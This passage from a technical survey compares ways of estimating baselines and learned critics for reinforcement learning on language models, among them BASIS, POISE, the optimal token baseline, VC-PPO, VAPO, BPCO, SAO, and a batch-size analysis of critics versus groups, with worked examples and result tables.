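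With shuffled data and groups of four, EBPO averaged 60.0%, only 1.3 points above GRPO on ordered data. For Qwen3-14B, both averages were 59.9%. A GRPO run on shuffled data would show whether topic order helps EBPO or mainly hurts GRPO.

### Predicting a prompt's baseline from other prompts

BASIS, Gong and colleagues' method, uses the batch more selectively than REINFORCE++. It starts with an estimate $\hat V_i$ for each prompt and compares these estimates with the rewards in the batch. If the policy is doing better than the estimates imply, BASIS raises all of them.

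The baseline for prompt $i$ is a weighted sum of the other prompts' rewards, with weights that would give the lowest error of any unbiased weighted sum if the estimates were exact. For 0/1 rewards, the variance of prompt $j$'s reward is $\hat V_j(1-\hat V_j)$, and the sum simplifies to

$$b_i = \hat V_i \cdot \frac{\sum_{j\neq i} r_j/(1-\hat V_j)}{\sum_{j\neq i} \hat V_j/(1-\hat V_j)}.$$

The fraction is a correction factor that is nearly the same for every prompt. Suppose $\hat V_i = 0.30$, and three other prompts have estimates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and rewards of 0, 1 and 1. The numerator is $0 + 2 + 5 = 7$ and the denominator is $0.25 + 1 + 4 = 5.25$, so the factor is 1.33 and the baseline is 0.40. With hundreds of prompts, a single reward affects the factor far less.

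The initial estimates come from responses that the policy generates before training, 64 per prompt in the main experiment. BASIS updates these estimates at each step by multiplying every prompt's odds of success by the same number, chosen so that the baselines best fit the batch's rewards. In the main runs, this multiplier settled at about 12. At that value, a prompt that the initial policy solved 20% of the time has an estimated success rate of 75%, and one solved 5% of the time has an estimated success rate of 39%.

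The method therefore fails when training helps some prompts much more than others. If the policy learns geometry but not algebra, BASIS raises the baselines for both. It also cannot update an initial estimate of exactly 0 or 1, and sets the baseline to 0 in both cases. That is sensible for a prompt that the policy never solves. For a prompt that it always solves, every correct response gets an advantage of +1 when it should get almost nothing. (Choosing the multiplier from the same batch also introduces a slight bias, which using the previous batch would avoid.)

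Gong and colleagues tested the estimates on a partly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using 256 responses per prompt to determine the true values. BASIS had 69% less squared error than the batch average. It also had less squared error than the average of a group of eight responses, and its error was about the same on easy and hard prompts.

They then trained Qwen3-4B with 512 responses per step under three update rules. GPG drops PPO's probability ratio, and GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response. The table gives average percent accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. They trained with BASIS for 150 steps and with the other methods for 300.

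| Update rule | No baseline | Batch average | BASIS | Group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.2 | 43.1 | 47.3 | 47.1 |
| GPG | 22.7 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 49.2 |
| GSPO | 45.8 | 49.5 | 48.1 | 50.2 |

How much a good baseline helped depended heavily on the update rule. Without one, GRPO and GPG collapsed during training, while GSPO finished within five points of its result with groups of eight. The plain batch average also did better than expected given its noise on hard and easy prompts, and under GSPO it beat BASIS at these step counts.

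With GRPO's update rule, BASIS took 8.3 hours and groups of eight took 15.5. BASIS finished sooner because it ran half as many steps, since 300 steps of it took 16.6 hours. A fair test of speed would compare the accuracy of both methods at the same step. These times also exclude generating the initial responses, 64 for each of 17,398 prompts. That is about 1.1 million responses, over 14 times as many as BASIS used in training. Generating them took a few hours, which Gong and colleagues spread over several experiments. Starting with only 8 responses per prompt would save most of that time, but it more than doubled the squared error of the baselines.

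### Reading the value from the policy's activations

The three previous methods get information about a prompt only from rewards. POISE, which *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* introduced in May 2026, also uses the policy's activations as it processes the prompt and generates an answer. Its value estimator is a probe, a small linear regression on those activations.

1. The policy writes two independent responses to each prompt.
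2. For each response, the program averages the activations of one layer over the last tokens of the prompt and over the last tokens of the reasoning. It adds the policy's average uncertainty about the next token.
3. The probe predicts the prompt's expected reward from these numbers.
4. Each response's baseline is the prediction made from the *other* response.
5. After computing the advantages, the program refits the probe on recent responses. The target for each one is the reward of the other response to the same prompt.

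Suppose the first response is correct and the second is not, and the probe predicts 0.55 from the first and 0.35 from the second. POISE subtracts the prediction made from the other response, so the first response gets an advantage of $1 - 0.35 = +0.65$ and the second gets $0 - 0.55 = -0.55$. Leave-one-out advantages would be +1 and −1. If both responses were correct, leave-one-out would give both zero, while POISE would give +0.65 and +0.45.

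The swap is necessary because a response's activations reflect what the policy wrote, so using them in that response's own baseline would bias the gradient. In a test on mathematics with Qwen3-4B, the full method reached 50.1% on seven benchmarks, while a version that used each response's own activations reached 40.7%. Using only the prompt's activations also avoids the bias, and it allows one response per prompt and twice as many prompts. That version reached 47.5%, so in this test the information in the second response helped more than the extra prompts.

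The main experiment trained two models on 92,000 prompts from six domains, including code, science and logic puzzles. All methods had the same compute budget. The table gives average scores on 17 benchmarks.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

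RLOO is the cleanest comparison for POISE because both sample two responses per prompt and differ mainly in the baseline. A perfect baseline would halve the sampling noise of a pair, and POISE's gain of about 1.6 points could plausibly come from part of that reduction. RLOO with pairs also did about as well as DAPO with groups of eight. This supports using more prompts when a batch covers several domains, although DAPO differs from RLOO in other ways.

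The probe depends on recent examples, so its predictions can be wrong when the policy's activations change faster than the probe can be refitted, or when a new kind of task appears. Neither problem showed up in the Qwen3-4B run, where the probe's accuracy was stable in checks every 40 steps. But all the rewards in that run were 0 or 1, and graded rewards from a noisy judge would be harder to predict.

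### The baseline with the least variance

All of these methods try to estimate the expected reward. Xu and Ding call it the optimal baseline, but that is true only if the size of a response's score is unrelated to its reward. In general, the variance depends on the baseline through $\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\,\|s\|^2\big]$, where $s$ is the score. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\|s\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]}.$$

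The baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate is an average reward that gives more weight to responses with large scores (gradients of their log-probability), because an error in their advantages moves the parameters further. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) credits the formula to Greensmith and colleagues (2004), among others.

In the two-response example from the beginning, $b^*$ can be far from the expected reward. At a success rate of 0.25, which is also the expected reward, the right response has score 0.75 and the wrong one −0.25. The right one therefore gets nine times the weight, which makes $b^* = 0.75$. The gradient estimate is then $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$ for the right response and $-0.75 \times (-0.25) = 0.1875$ for the wrong one. Both equal the true gradient, so the variance is zero.

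This result is perfect only because the policy has one parameter and two responses. At the same success rate of 0.25, if incorrect responses have twice the average squared score of correct ones, $b^*$ is 0.14, and using it as the baseline instead of 0.25 cuts the noise by about 9%.

Li and colleagues extend the idea to tokens. Their baseline at position $t$ is

$$b_t = \frac{\sum_i r_i\,W_{i,t}}{\sum_i W_{i,t}}, \qquad W_{i,t} = \sum_{j\le t} \|s_{i,j}\|^2,$$

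where $s_{i,j}$ is the score of token $j$ in response $i$. Suppose a correct and an incorrect response have accumulated weights of 10 and 30 by token 100. The baseline there is 0.25. If the weights are 60 and 40 by token 600, it has risen to 0.60, and the correct response's advantage has fallen from 0.75 to 0.40.

Computing each token's true score would take a separate backward pass, so Li and colleagues replace the squared score with $1 - 2\pi(y_t) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2$, which is computed from the policy's output, with the sum running over the vocabulary. If the policy gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the expression equals 0.02 when the likely token is sampled and 1.62 when the unlikely one is.

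The word "optimal" in the name depends on strong approximations. The exact formula includes products of the scores of different tokens, which Li and colleagues simplify by assuming that scores within a response tend to point in similar directions. But a token's score averages to zero given the prefix, so the products of different tokens' scores also average to zero. The baseline also includes the response's own reward. A higher learning rate can fully correct for this in a plain group average, but not here, because the weight on that reward varies between responses. When only one response is still running, the baseline equals that response's reward, so its remaining tokens get no credit or blame.

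The table gives the average of each method's best scores on four mathematics benchmarks, in percent, with groups of 16.

| Baseline | Qwen3-8B-Base, text only | Qwen2.5-7B, with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Group average (GRPO) | 57.0 | 45.6 |
| Weighted by response length | 60.1 | 48.1 |
| Weighted by whole-response score | 58.6 | 47.5 |
| Optimal token baseline | 61.5 | 58.4 |

The baseline also kept training from collapsing. With GRPO, the gradient suddenly grew and accuracy fell after several hundred steps. The baseline performed about as well with groups of four as with groups of 32, and the smaller groups used about two thirds fewer tokens.

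These gains are large for a change of baseline, and lower variance may not be the only cause. In the Python experiment, SimpleTIR, a method that discards invalid episodes, reached 54.5%, which suggests that a few bad episodes caused much of the harm to training. The token baseline gives no weight to the end of the longest response in each group, and many of those failures could occur there. Li and colleagues could test this by giving the same tokens zero advantage in an ordinary GRPO run.

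## Learned critics for language models

POISE's probe is a linear regression that makes one prediction per response. A critic is usually a whole language model whose last layer outputs a single number, and it predicts the expected final reward at every token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that one pass over a finished response produces all of these predictions. Estimating them by sampling continuations at every token would take thousands of extra responses. The critic also uses the same parameters for all prompts, so it can apply what it learned from one problem to another, and it needs only one response per prompt.

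Suppose the task is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47, because six numbers are divisible by both. A response forgets the overlap, and a well-trained critic makes these predictions:

| Step | Prediction before | Prediction after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts 33 multiples of 3 | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| Counts 20 multiples of 5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
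| Adds them to get 53 (mistake) | 0.65 | 0.08 | −0.57 |
| Answers 53 | 0.08 | reward 0 | −0.08 |

The large drop identifies the third step as the mistake. Even if the critic has never seen this problem, it could have learned from other counting problems that responses ignoring an overlap usually fail.

### Baseline or bootstrapping

The parameter $\lambda$ of generalized advantage estimation determines whether training uses that drop. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic is only a baseline. The four steps get advantages of −0.55, −0.60, −0.65 and −0.08, so the two correct steps are penalised along with the mistake. At $\lambda = 0$, which is pure bootstrapping, the advantages are the changes in the last column.

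The two uses differ in what a wrong prediction does. Let $e_t$ be the critic's error just before token $t$. With $\gamma = 1$, these errors change the estimated advantage of token $t$ by

$$-\,e_t \;+\; (1-\lambda)\big(e_{t+1} + \lambda\, e_{t+2} + \lambda^2 e_{t+3} + \cdots\big).$$

The first term depends only on the prefix, so it is the same whichever token the policy writes next. Like any baseline error, it adds variance but averages to zero in the gradient. The remaining terms are errors about text after the token. They can vary with the choice of token, so they bias the gradient. They disappear if $\lambda = 1$ or if the critic is exact.

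Suppose the critic wrongly predicts 0.45 after the second step instead of 0.65. At $\lambda = 1$, the third step gets an advantage of −0.45 instead of −0.65, but every alternative third step would get the same shift, so the shift cancels out of the expected gradient. At $\lambda = 0$, the correct second step gets an advantage of $0.45 - 0.60 = -0.15$ every time the policy writes it.

A developer can rely on the critic even more by using it as the reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) freezes and calibrates the critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics, then uses it as the only reward for further training. With the critic as a continuous reward, the policy at first outperformed PPO with real rewards, but it later lost that gain.

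### Why critics failed on long reasoning

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied PPO on long chains of thought, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics with $\lambda = 0.95$ and a critic that started as a copy of a reward model, both common in training on human preferences. The responses soon became much shorter, and accuracy on AIME fell.

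Yuan and colleagues traced part of the failure to initializing the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses, and it tends to score unfinished text lower the earlier the text breaks off. When it serves as a critic, its predictions therefore rise over the course of almost every response, and each rise looks like progress. They found that advantages were too high, especially for early tokens, and concluded that this pushed the policy toward short responses.

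That explanation leaves out a step, because a bonus that depended only on a token's position would cancel out, as a baseline does. More likely, the reward model gives higher scores to text that looks nearly finished. A token that begins a conclusion then raises the prediction more than one that begins another check of the work, and training favours the conclusion.

The other part of the failure was that the final reward faded before it reached early tokens. At $\lambda = 0.95$, its weight is already down to 0.006 at a distance of 100 tokens. The critic had the same problem as the policy, because the usual training target for its prediction is

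$$\hat V_t = V_t^{\text{old}} + \hat A_t .$$

When $\lambda = 0.95$, this target consists mostly of the critic's own predictions over roughly the next 20 tokens. In a response of several thousand tokens, information about whether the answer was right takes many updates to reach the critic's predictions at the start, and the policy keeps changing during those updates.

### The repairs of 2025

Yuan and colleagues' VC-PPO changes PPO in two ways. Before reinforcement learning, it trains the critic on responses sampled from a fixed policy to predict the final reward from every token. It then uses separate values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy. The critic's $\lambda$ is 1, so its target is the final reward, while the policy's $\lambda$ is slightly below 1 to reduce variance.

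The table gives accuracy on AIME in percent, with a context limit of 8,000 tokens.

| Method | Policy's $\lambda$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| GRPO | – | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 0.90 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4 |

With $\lambda = 1$, where the critic was only a baseline, VC-PPO did worse than GRPO. Adding some bootstrapping raised accuracy by 12 points, so the reduction in variance outweighed the added bias. In a longer comparison with 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% on AIME 2024 and GRPO reached 38.9%. Their scores were within 0.6 points of each other on graduate-level science questions and programming contests, which made up little of the training data.

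Yuan and colleagues also argue that any value function can be used in the policy's advantage without adding bias. Their derivation correctly removes the prediction at the current token but leaves the predictions at later tokens. The claim therefore holds when the value function is used only as a baseline, but not when $\lambda < 1$, as the error formula above shows.

A month later, the same researchers and others at ByteDance published *VAPO* (2025), which adapts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length of the response. The weights $1, \lambda, \lambda^2, \dots$ add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is roughly how many tokens ahead the estimate looks. VAPO sets this to a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the response's length $l$:

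$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha l \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

With VAPO's $\alpha$ of 0.05, the advantage estimate extends about 500 tokens ahead in a 10,000-token response, compared with 20 tokens at a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95. Wei and colleagues note that for long responses, the weight of the final reward at the first token stays close to $e^{-1/\alpha}$ regardless of length.

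| Setting | Reward's weight at first token, 1,000 tokens | Same, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0.95$ | $5 \times 10^{-23}$ | effectively 0 |
| $\lambda = 0.99$ | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-44}$ |
| $\alpha = 0.05$ | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| $\alpha = 0.4$ | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| $\alpha = 1.5$ | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Under VAPO's setting, the first tokens still depend on the critic. The 2026 settings in the last two rows give the actual reward much more weight.

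VAPO combined the critic repairs with several changes to the policy update. The next table shows its accuracy on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-32B after removing one component at a time.

| Component removed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Critic pretraining | 11 |
| Separate $\lambda$ for critic and policy | 33 |
| Length-dependent $\lambda$ | 45 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token | 53 |
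| Extra imitation loss on correct responses | 54 |
| Sixteen responses per prompt | 55 |

Plain PPO scored 5% and DAPO 50%. Pretraining the critic mattered most, because without it the run collapsed much as plain PPO did. Three repeated runs of the full method peaked at 60% to 61%, so the larger drops in score are much larger than the variation between runs.

VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO is weaker evidence for the value of critics, because VAPO's imitation loss, which DAPO did not have, added about 6 points. VAPO, the strongest critic-based method in the spring of 2025, also still used groups, sampling 16 responses for each of 512 prompts.

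### Testing a critic recipe one part at a time

A June 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues still describes bootstrapping as largely unexplored for language models. Two months later, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, looked for the remaining causes of instability. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve. A sound method should earn nearly full reward on such a small set, so failure points to a fault in the method.

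Ordinary PPO failed this test even at $\lambda = 1$, where critic errors cause no bias, apparently because of its clipping rule. If the ratio of new to old probability is capped at 1.2, a token with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012, while one with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6. DPPO, which instead limits the change in probability itself, made training stable. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 made it unstable again, so Qi and colleagues used that setting to look for faults in the critic.

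One fault was that the critic could predict impossible values. With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected reward must lie between 0 and 1, but a standard linear output has no limits. Qi and colleagues pass the output $z$ through

$$V = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z,$$

which turns outputs of 0, 1 and 10 into predictions of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.97. This stopped the extreme predictions and let the training reward approach 1.

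As in VC-PPO, they then trained the critic on the final reward alone, which made training faster and more stable. They also found that explained variance, a popular measure of critic quality, can mislead. It is the share of the variation in the target that the critic's predictions account for. When the target was partly bootstrapped, explained variance rose almost to 1 while training was still unstable, because the critic was largely predicting its own earlier predictions.

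Qi and colleagues next stopped normalising advantages. Many PPO programs subtract the batch's average advantage from each advantage and divide by the standard deviation of the batch's advantages. As the policy nears full reward, the true advantages shrink, and the division enlarges what is left, much of which is noise. They also object that subtracting the average can turn a small positive advantage negative, but this matters less because subtracting the same number from every advantage only changes the baseline. On a larger dataset, removing the normalisation gave only a modest improvement.

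The full recipe, BPCO, also uses length-dependent $\lambda$ with $\alpha = 0.4$. Qi and colleagues compared it with two other methods on about 40,300 mathematics problems. All three used DPPO's clipping rule and the same number of responses per step. One of the other methods used a critic with separate and length-dependent $\lambda$ but without the bounded output or raw advantages. The other was Dr. GRPO with 16 responses per prompt. BPCO, with one response per prompt, had the highest training reward and accuracy on AIME 2025.

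BPCO beat Dr. GRPO on one of two 30-billion-parameter models and matched it on the other. On open-ended prompts that a judge graded against a rubric, BPCO learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up.

The policy update was the same throughout, so this is good evidence that a well-built critic can replace a group. But BPCO also trained on 16 times as many prompts per step, so the result does not show that token-level credit is the reason. The comparison also matched only the number of responses, and did not count the computation and memory that the critic requires.

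### Showing the critic what the policy cannot see

The developer discards the critic after training, so it can use information that the policy will not have. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, call this a privileged value function and give a condition under which it leaves the gradient unbiased. Let $h_t$ be the prefix, $y_t$ the next token, and $z$ the hidden information. If $z$ is independent of $y_t$ once $h_t$ is known, then

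$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(h_t,z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t) \,\big|\, h_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[b(h_t,z) \mid h_t\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t) \,\big|\, h_t\big] = 0,$$

because a score averages to zero.

A reference solution meets the condition because it was fixed before the policy wrote anything. The other responses in the group and their rewards also meet it. The rest of the current response, its reward and any later feedback on it generally do not, because they can depend on the token in question. The condition applies only to the critic's use as a baseline, so if $\lambda < 1$, errors in its later predictions still cause bias.

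In practice, a critic can gain a lot from seeing a reference answer or the other responses to the same prompt. For example, judging a half-filled sudoku grid without the solution requires solving much of the puzzle, while checking it against the solved grid is easy. A perfect critic would gain nothing from either, because the problem already determines the reference answer, and the other responses are independent of the current one given the prompt.

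Venkatraman and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B and $\lambda = 1$, so the hidden information could help only by reducing variance. The last column ranks the methods by reward at the end of training.

| Task | Hidden information | Responses per prompt | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles | Correct answer | 1 | Privileged critic, ordinary critic |
| Reasoning puzzles | Correct answer | 8 | Privileged critic, ordinary critic, group average |
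| Predicting program inputs and outputs | Other responses and their rewards | 4 | Privileged critic, group average, ordinary critic |
| Sudoku over many turns | Solved grid | 4 | Privileged critic, group average, ordinary critic |

The gain over an ordinary critic was largest on sudoku and smallest on the puzzles with eight responses, and the improvement in explained variance followed the same pattern, which supports the paper's explanation. But the rewards come from training tasks, with two or three seeds each, and the group-average runs used less computation.

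Qi and colleagues obtained more mixed results from hidden information. Showing the critic the reference answer improved accuracy on AIME 2025 when training used 40,300 problems. With 1,460 problems, accuracy rose faster but began to fall sooner, a sign of overfitting. For open-ended prompts, showing the critic the grading rubric improved its predictions but not the policy.

An ordinary critic lost to the group's average on two of the tasks above, and a developer can't easily know in advance when this will happen. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore also propose TETHER, which mixes the two baselines:

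$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\,b_i^{\text{LOO}} + \rho\,V_{i,t},$$

where $b_i^{\text{LOO}}$ is the average reward of the other responses and $V_{i,t}$ is the critic's prediction. If these are 0.25 and 0.60 and $\rho = 0.4$, the baseline is 0.39. After each batch, the program finds the $\rho$ that would have predicted the rewards best,

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\sum_{i,t}\,(r_i - b_i^{\text{LOO}})(V_{i,t} - b_i^{\text{LOO}})}{\sum_{i,t}\,(V_{i,t} - b_i^{\text{LOO}})^2},$$

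and moves a running average toward it. The new value applies only to the next batch, because otherwise a response's own reward would influence its baseline.

Training starts at $\rho = 0$, which uses only the group's average. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. Compared with the group's average, it did better on two tasks, about the same on one, and worse on sudoku. Surprisingly, $\rho$ rose highest on sudoku, where the critic alone had done worst. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the critic eventually became accurate on sudoku, but that relying on it too early had set the policy back. They had pretrained the critic for only 20 steps.

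Adding a little bootstrapping, by lowering the policy's $\lambda$ from 1 to about 0.99989, clearly improved both kinds of critic on the reasoning puzzles. At this value, the reward has a weight of 0.4 at the first token of an 8,192-token response. Earlier studies that compared only $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$ would have missed the improvement.

### Smaller critics

A smaller critic would avoid much of the memory use that led developers to drop critics. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* that a critic with 0.6 billion parameters could help train a policy with 8 billion, though less well than a full-size critic. A single critic with 1.7 billion parameters failed with a 14-billion-parameter policy.

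Averaging the predictions of two critics should help only if their errors differ. If each critic's error has variance $s^2$ and the errors have correlation $c$, the average has error variance $s^2(1+c)/2$, which is no improvement at $c = 1$. Two critics that start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same responses end up almost identical. AsyPPO therefore splits the responses to each prompt between the critics, so that both learn about every prompt but from different examples.

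With this split, two 1.7-billion-parameter critics could train the 14-billion-parameter policy. Two 4-billion-parameter critics did best, averaging about 3 points more than GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks. Compared with a full-size critic, AsyPPO cut peak memory by about 20% and time per step by about 20 seconds. Using more than two critics brought little further benefit.

AsyPPO also skips the policy update on the 20% of tokens where its critics agree most, on the theory that little remains to learn there. This added about 6 points when training reused each batch four times. The 20% of tokens where the critics disagree most are excluded from a bonus for randomness. GRPO had neither addition, so its 3-point deficit can't be attributed to the critics alone. AsyPPO saves memory, but it doesn't reduce sampling, since it worked best with 32 responses per prompt.

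### A critic that reads only the prompt

*SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to the whole response instead of to individual tokens. Its critic predicts the success rate from the prompt, and every token in the response gets the reward minus that prediction. GRPO estimates the same advantage, before any division by the standard deviation, but SPPO needs only one response per prompt.

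The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks for two DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models.

| Method | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| PPO with a token-level critic | 44.1 | 56.4 |
| RLOO | 46.2 | 57.0 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 47.1 | 57.4 |
| SPPO | 48.1 | 58.1 |
| SPPO with a 1.5B critic | – | 58.6 |

SPPO scored within about a point of GRPO and reportedly reached GRPO's best result 5.9 times faster, because it generated far fewer responses per update. The smaller critic worked at least as well as the full-size one and reduced memory use by 12.8%.

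This success did not require an accurate critic. On 200 prompts, the critic's predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the true success rates, but they varied too little, from about 0.5 for the hardest prompts to about 0.8 for the easiest. On a prompt with a 5% success rate, a prediction of 0.5 is as noisy a baseline as a batch average of 0.5, and far noisier than the average of a group of eight. On a prompt with a 95% success rate, a prediction of 0.8 gives 1.5 times the noise of a perfect baseline. The speed advantage therefore probably comes from batches that are more varied and take less compute, despite a worse baseline.

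Wang, Li and colleagues argue that token-level critics are unsuited to long reasoning. In their examples, the critic's predictions for correct and incorrect responses overlapped until the last few tokens. They also object that a correct response's advantage vanishes once the critic predicts that the answer is correct, but it should vanish then, since tokens written after the outcome is settled deserve no credit.

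Their PPO runs used $\lambda = 1$, so the critic's errors added noise but no bias. Qi and colleagues saw PPO collapse with $\lambda = 1$ until they changed the clipping rule. The weak PPO result is therefore poor evidence against token-level critics in general.

### One response at a time for agents

Groups are especially inconvenient for training agents, whose episodes vary widely in length. In asynchronous training, some machines keep generating episodes while others update the policy. A group can't be used until its slowest episode finishes, and by then the policy that generated the others is out of date. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train on each episode soon after it finishes, with a critic as the baseline. Their method, SAO, was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

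SAO makes several changes to the critic:

1. It pretrains the critic on much more data than usual.
2. It updates the critic twice for every policy update, so that the predictions keep up with the policy.
3. It freezes the critic's attention layers, where Hou and colleagues had found unusually large gradients.
4. It skips tool output when it calculates advantages. The last token of one action is compared directly with the first token of the next.

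The last change removes predictions in the middle of text that the policy didn't write, and it keeps a long tool output from shrinking the weight of later rewards. Hou and colleagues say that it filters out randomness in the environment, but it does so only in part. The critic has read the tool's output by the time it makes its next prediction, so that prediction still rises if a search happens to return a useful page.

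SAO sets $\alpha$ to 1.5, so the final reward gets about half the weight even at the first token. It also ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated them, which is stricter than PPO's clipping. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with Python. Each update used 128 episodes, which the GRPO runs sampled in groups of eight.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
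|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 |
| GRPO with SAO's clipping | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| SAO, one critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| SAO, attention layers not frozen | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Average of a prompt's last eight rewards as baseline | 79.8 | 55.3 |

The stricter clipping raised GRPO's scores by 9 to 16 points. Without it, GRPO had collapsed after about 160 steps. Replacing groups with SAO's critic added another 4 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the model scored 23.0% before training, 27.0% after GRPO with the new clipping, and 29.8% after SAO. The value of the individual critic changes is less certain. Freezing the attention layers, for example, made a difference of 6.7 points on one benchmark and 0.3 on the other.

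The running average did hardly better than no training, although Xu and Ding's more elaborate running estimate had matched GRPO on single attempts.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether an agent's critic should work on whole turns rather than single tokens. After 400 steps, the agent scored 89.8% on AIME 2025 with token-level advantages. When all tokens in a turn shared the same advantage, it scored 87.3% if the critic predicted from the turn's last token and 85.8% if the critic's predictions were averaged over the turn.

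## Critics and groups compared at equal batch size and compute

SAO beat GRPO with batches of 128 episodes, and most other studies of critics also tested a single batch size. Their results may not carry over to other batch sizes, because a larger batch reduces the variance of a gradient estimate but not its bias. A critic that reduces variance but adds bias could win with a few hundred responses per update and lose with a few thousand. Wei and colleagues looked for such a crossover in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

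### The experiments

| | Control tasks | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Small network | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Longest episode | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 64 turns, 65,536 tokens |
| Responses per batch | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Policy updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The control tasks were Pendulum, where the policy swings a pole up and balances it, and HalfCheetah, where it moves a simulated runner forward. The policy received its reward only at the end of an episode, as in most language-model training. The terminal agents typed commands to complete a task, and hidden tests determined the reward.

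Within each setting, PPO and GRPO started from the same policy, updated it by the same rule and used the same number of responses per batch. GRPO usually sampled 16 responses per prompt, and PPO sampled one. PPO used the length-dependent $\lambda$ from VAPO, with $\alpha$ set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. A smaller $\alpha$ means more bootstrapping.

### Alignment and noise scale

Optimisers such as Adam largely ignore the overall size of a gradient, so Wei and colleagues compare directions. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $\mu$ the average of an estimator over endless repetitions. The estimator's alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between $\mu$ and $g$. Its noise scale is $\nu = V/\|\mu\|^2$, where $V$ is the variance per response. For a batch of $N$ responses, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is approximately

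$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/N}}.$$

The estimate's component along $g$ averages $c\|\mu\|$. Noise increases the estimate's typical length to $\|\mu\|\sqrt{1+\nu/N}$, and dividing the component by this length gives the formula. With a batch as large as the noise scale, the cosine is 71% of $c$, and increasing the batch size cannot raise it above $c$.

GRPO without division by the standard deviation has $c = 1$, because including a response's own reward in the average changes only the length of the expected gradient. A critic that bootstraps usually has a lower $c$. Suppose GRPO has a noise scale of 2,000, a heavily bootstrapped critic has $c = 0.90$ and a noise scale of 1,000, and a lightly bootstrapped critic has $c = 0.99$ and a noise scale of 1,500.

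| Responses per batch | GRPO | Heavy bootstrapping | Light bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 1,024 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 4,096 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 16,384 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 65,536 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

Setting the two cosines equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO. If $k$ is the square of PPO's alignment divided by the square of GRPO's, this batch size is

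$$N^* = \frac{k\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - \nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1-k}.$$

For heavy bootstrapping, $k = 0.81$ and the crossover batch size is $(0.81 \times 2{,}000 - 1{,}000)/0.19 \approx 3{,}300$ responses. For light bootstrapping it is about 23,000, and GRPO's lead beyond that point never exceeds 0.01, so a training run would probably show no difference. Doubling both noise scales doubles the crossover batch size.

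### Why longer episodes need larger batches

Let $H$ be the number of actions in an episode, and let every reward lie between 0 and 1. The score of the episode is the sum of $H$ scores, one per action, and the products of scores from different actions average to zero, as they do for tokens. The expected squared length of the sum is therefore the sum of the $H$ expected squared lengths. If none of them exceeds a constant $C$, then

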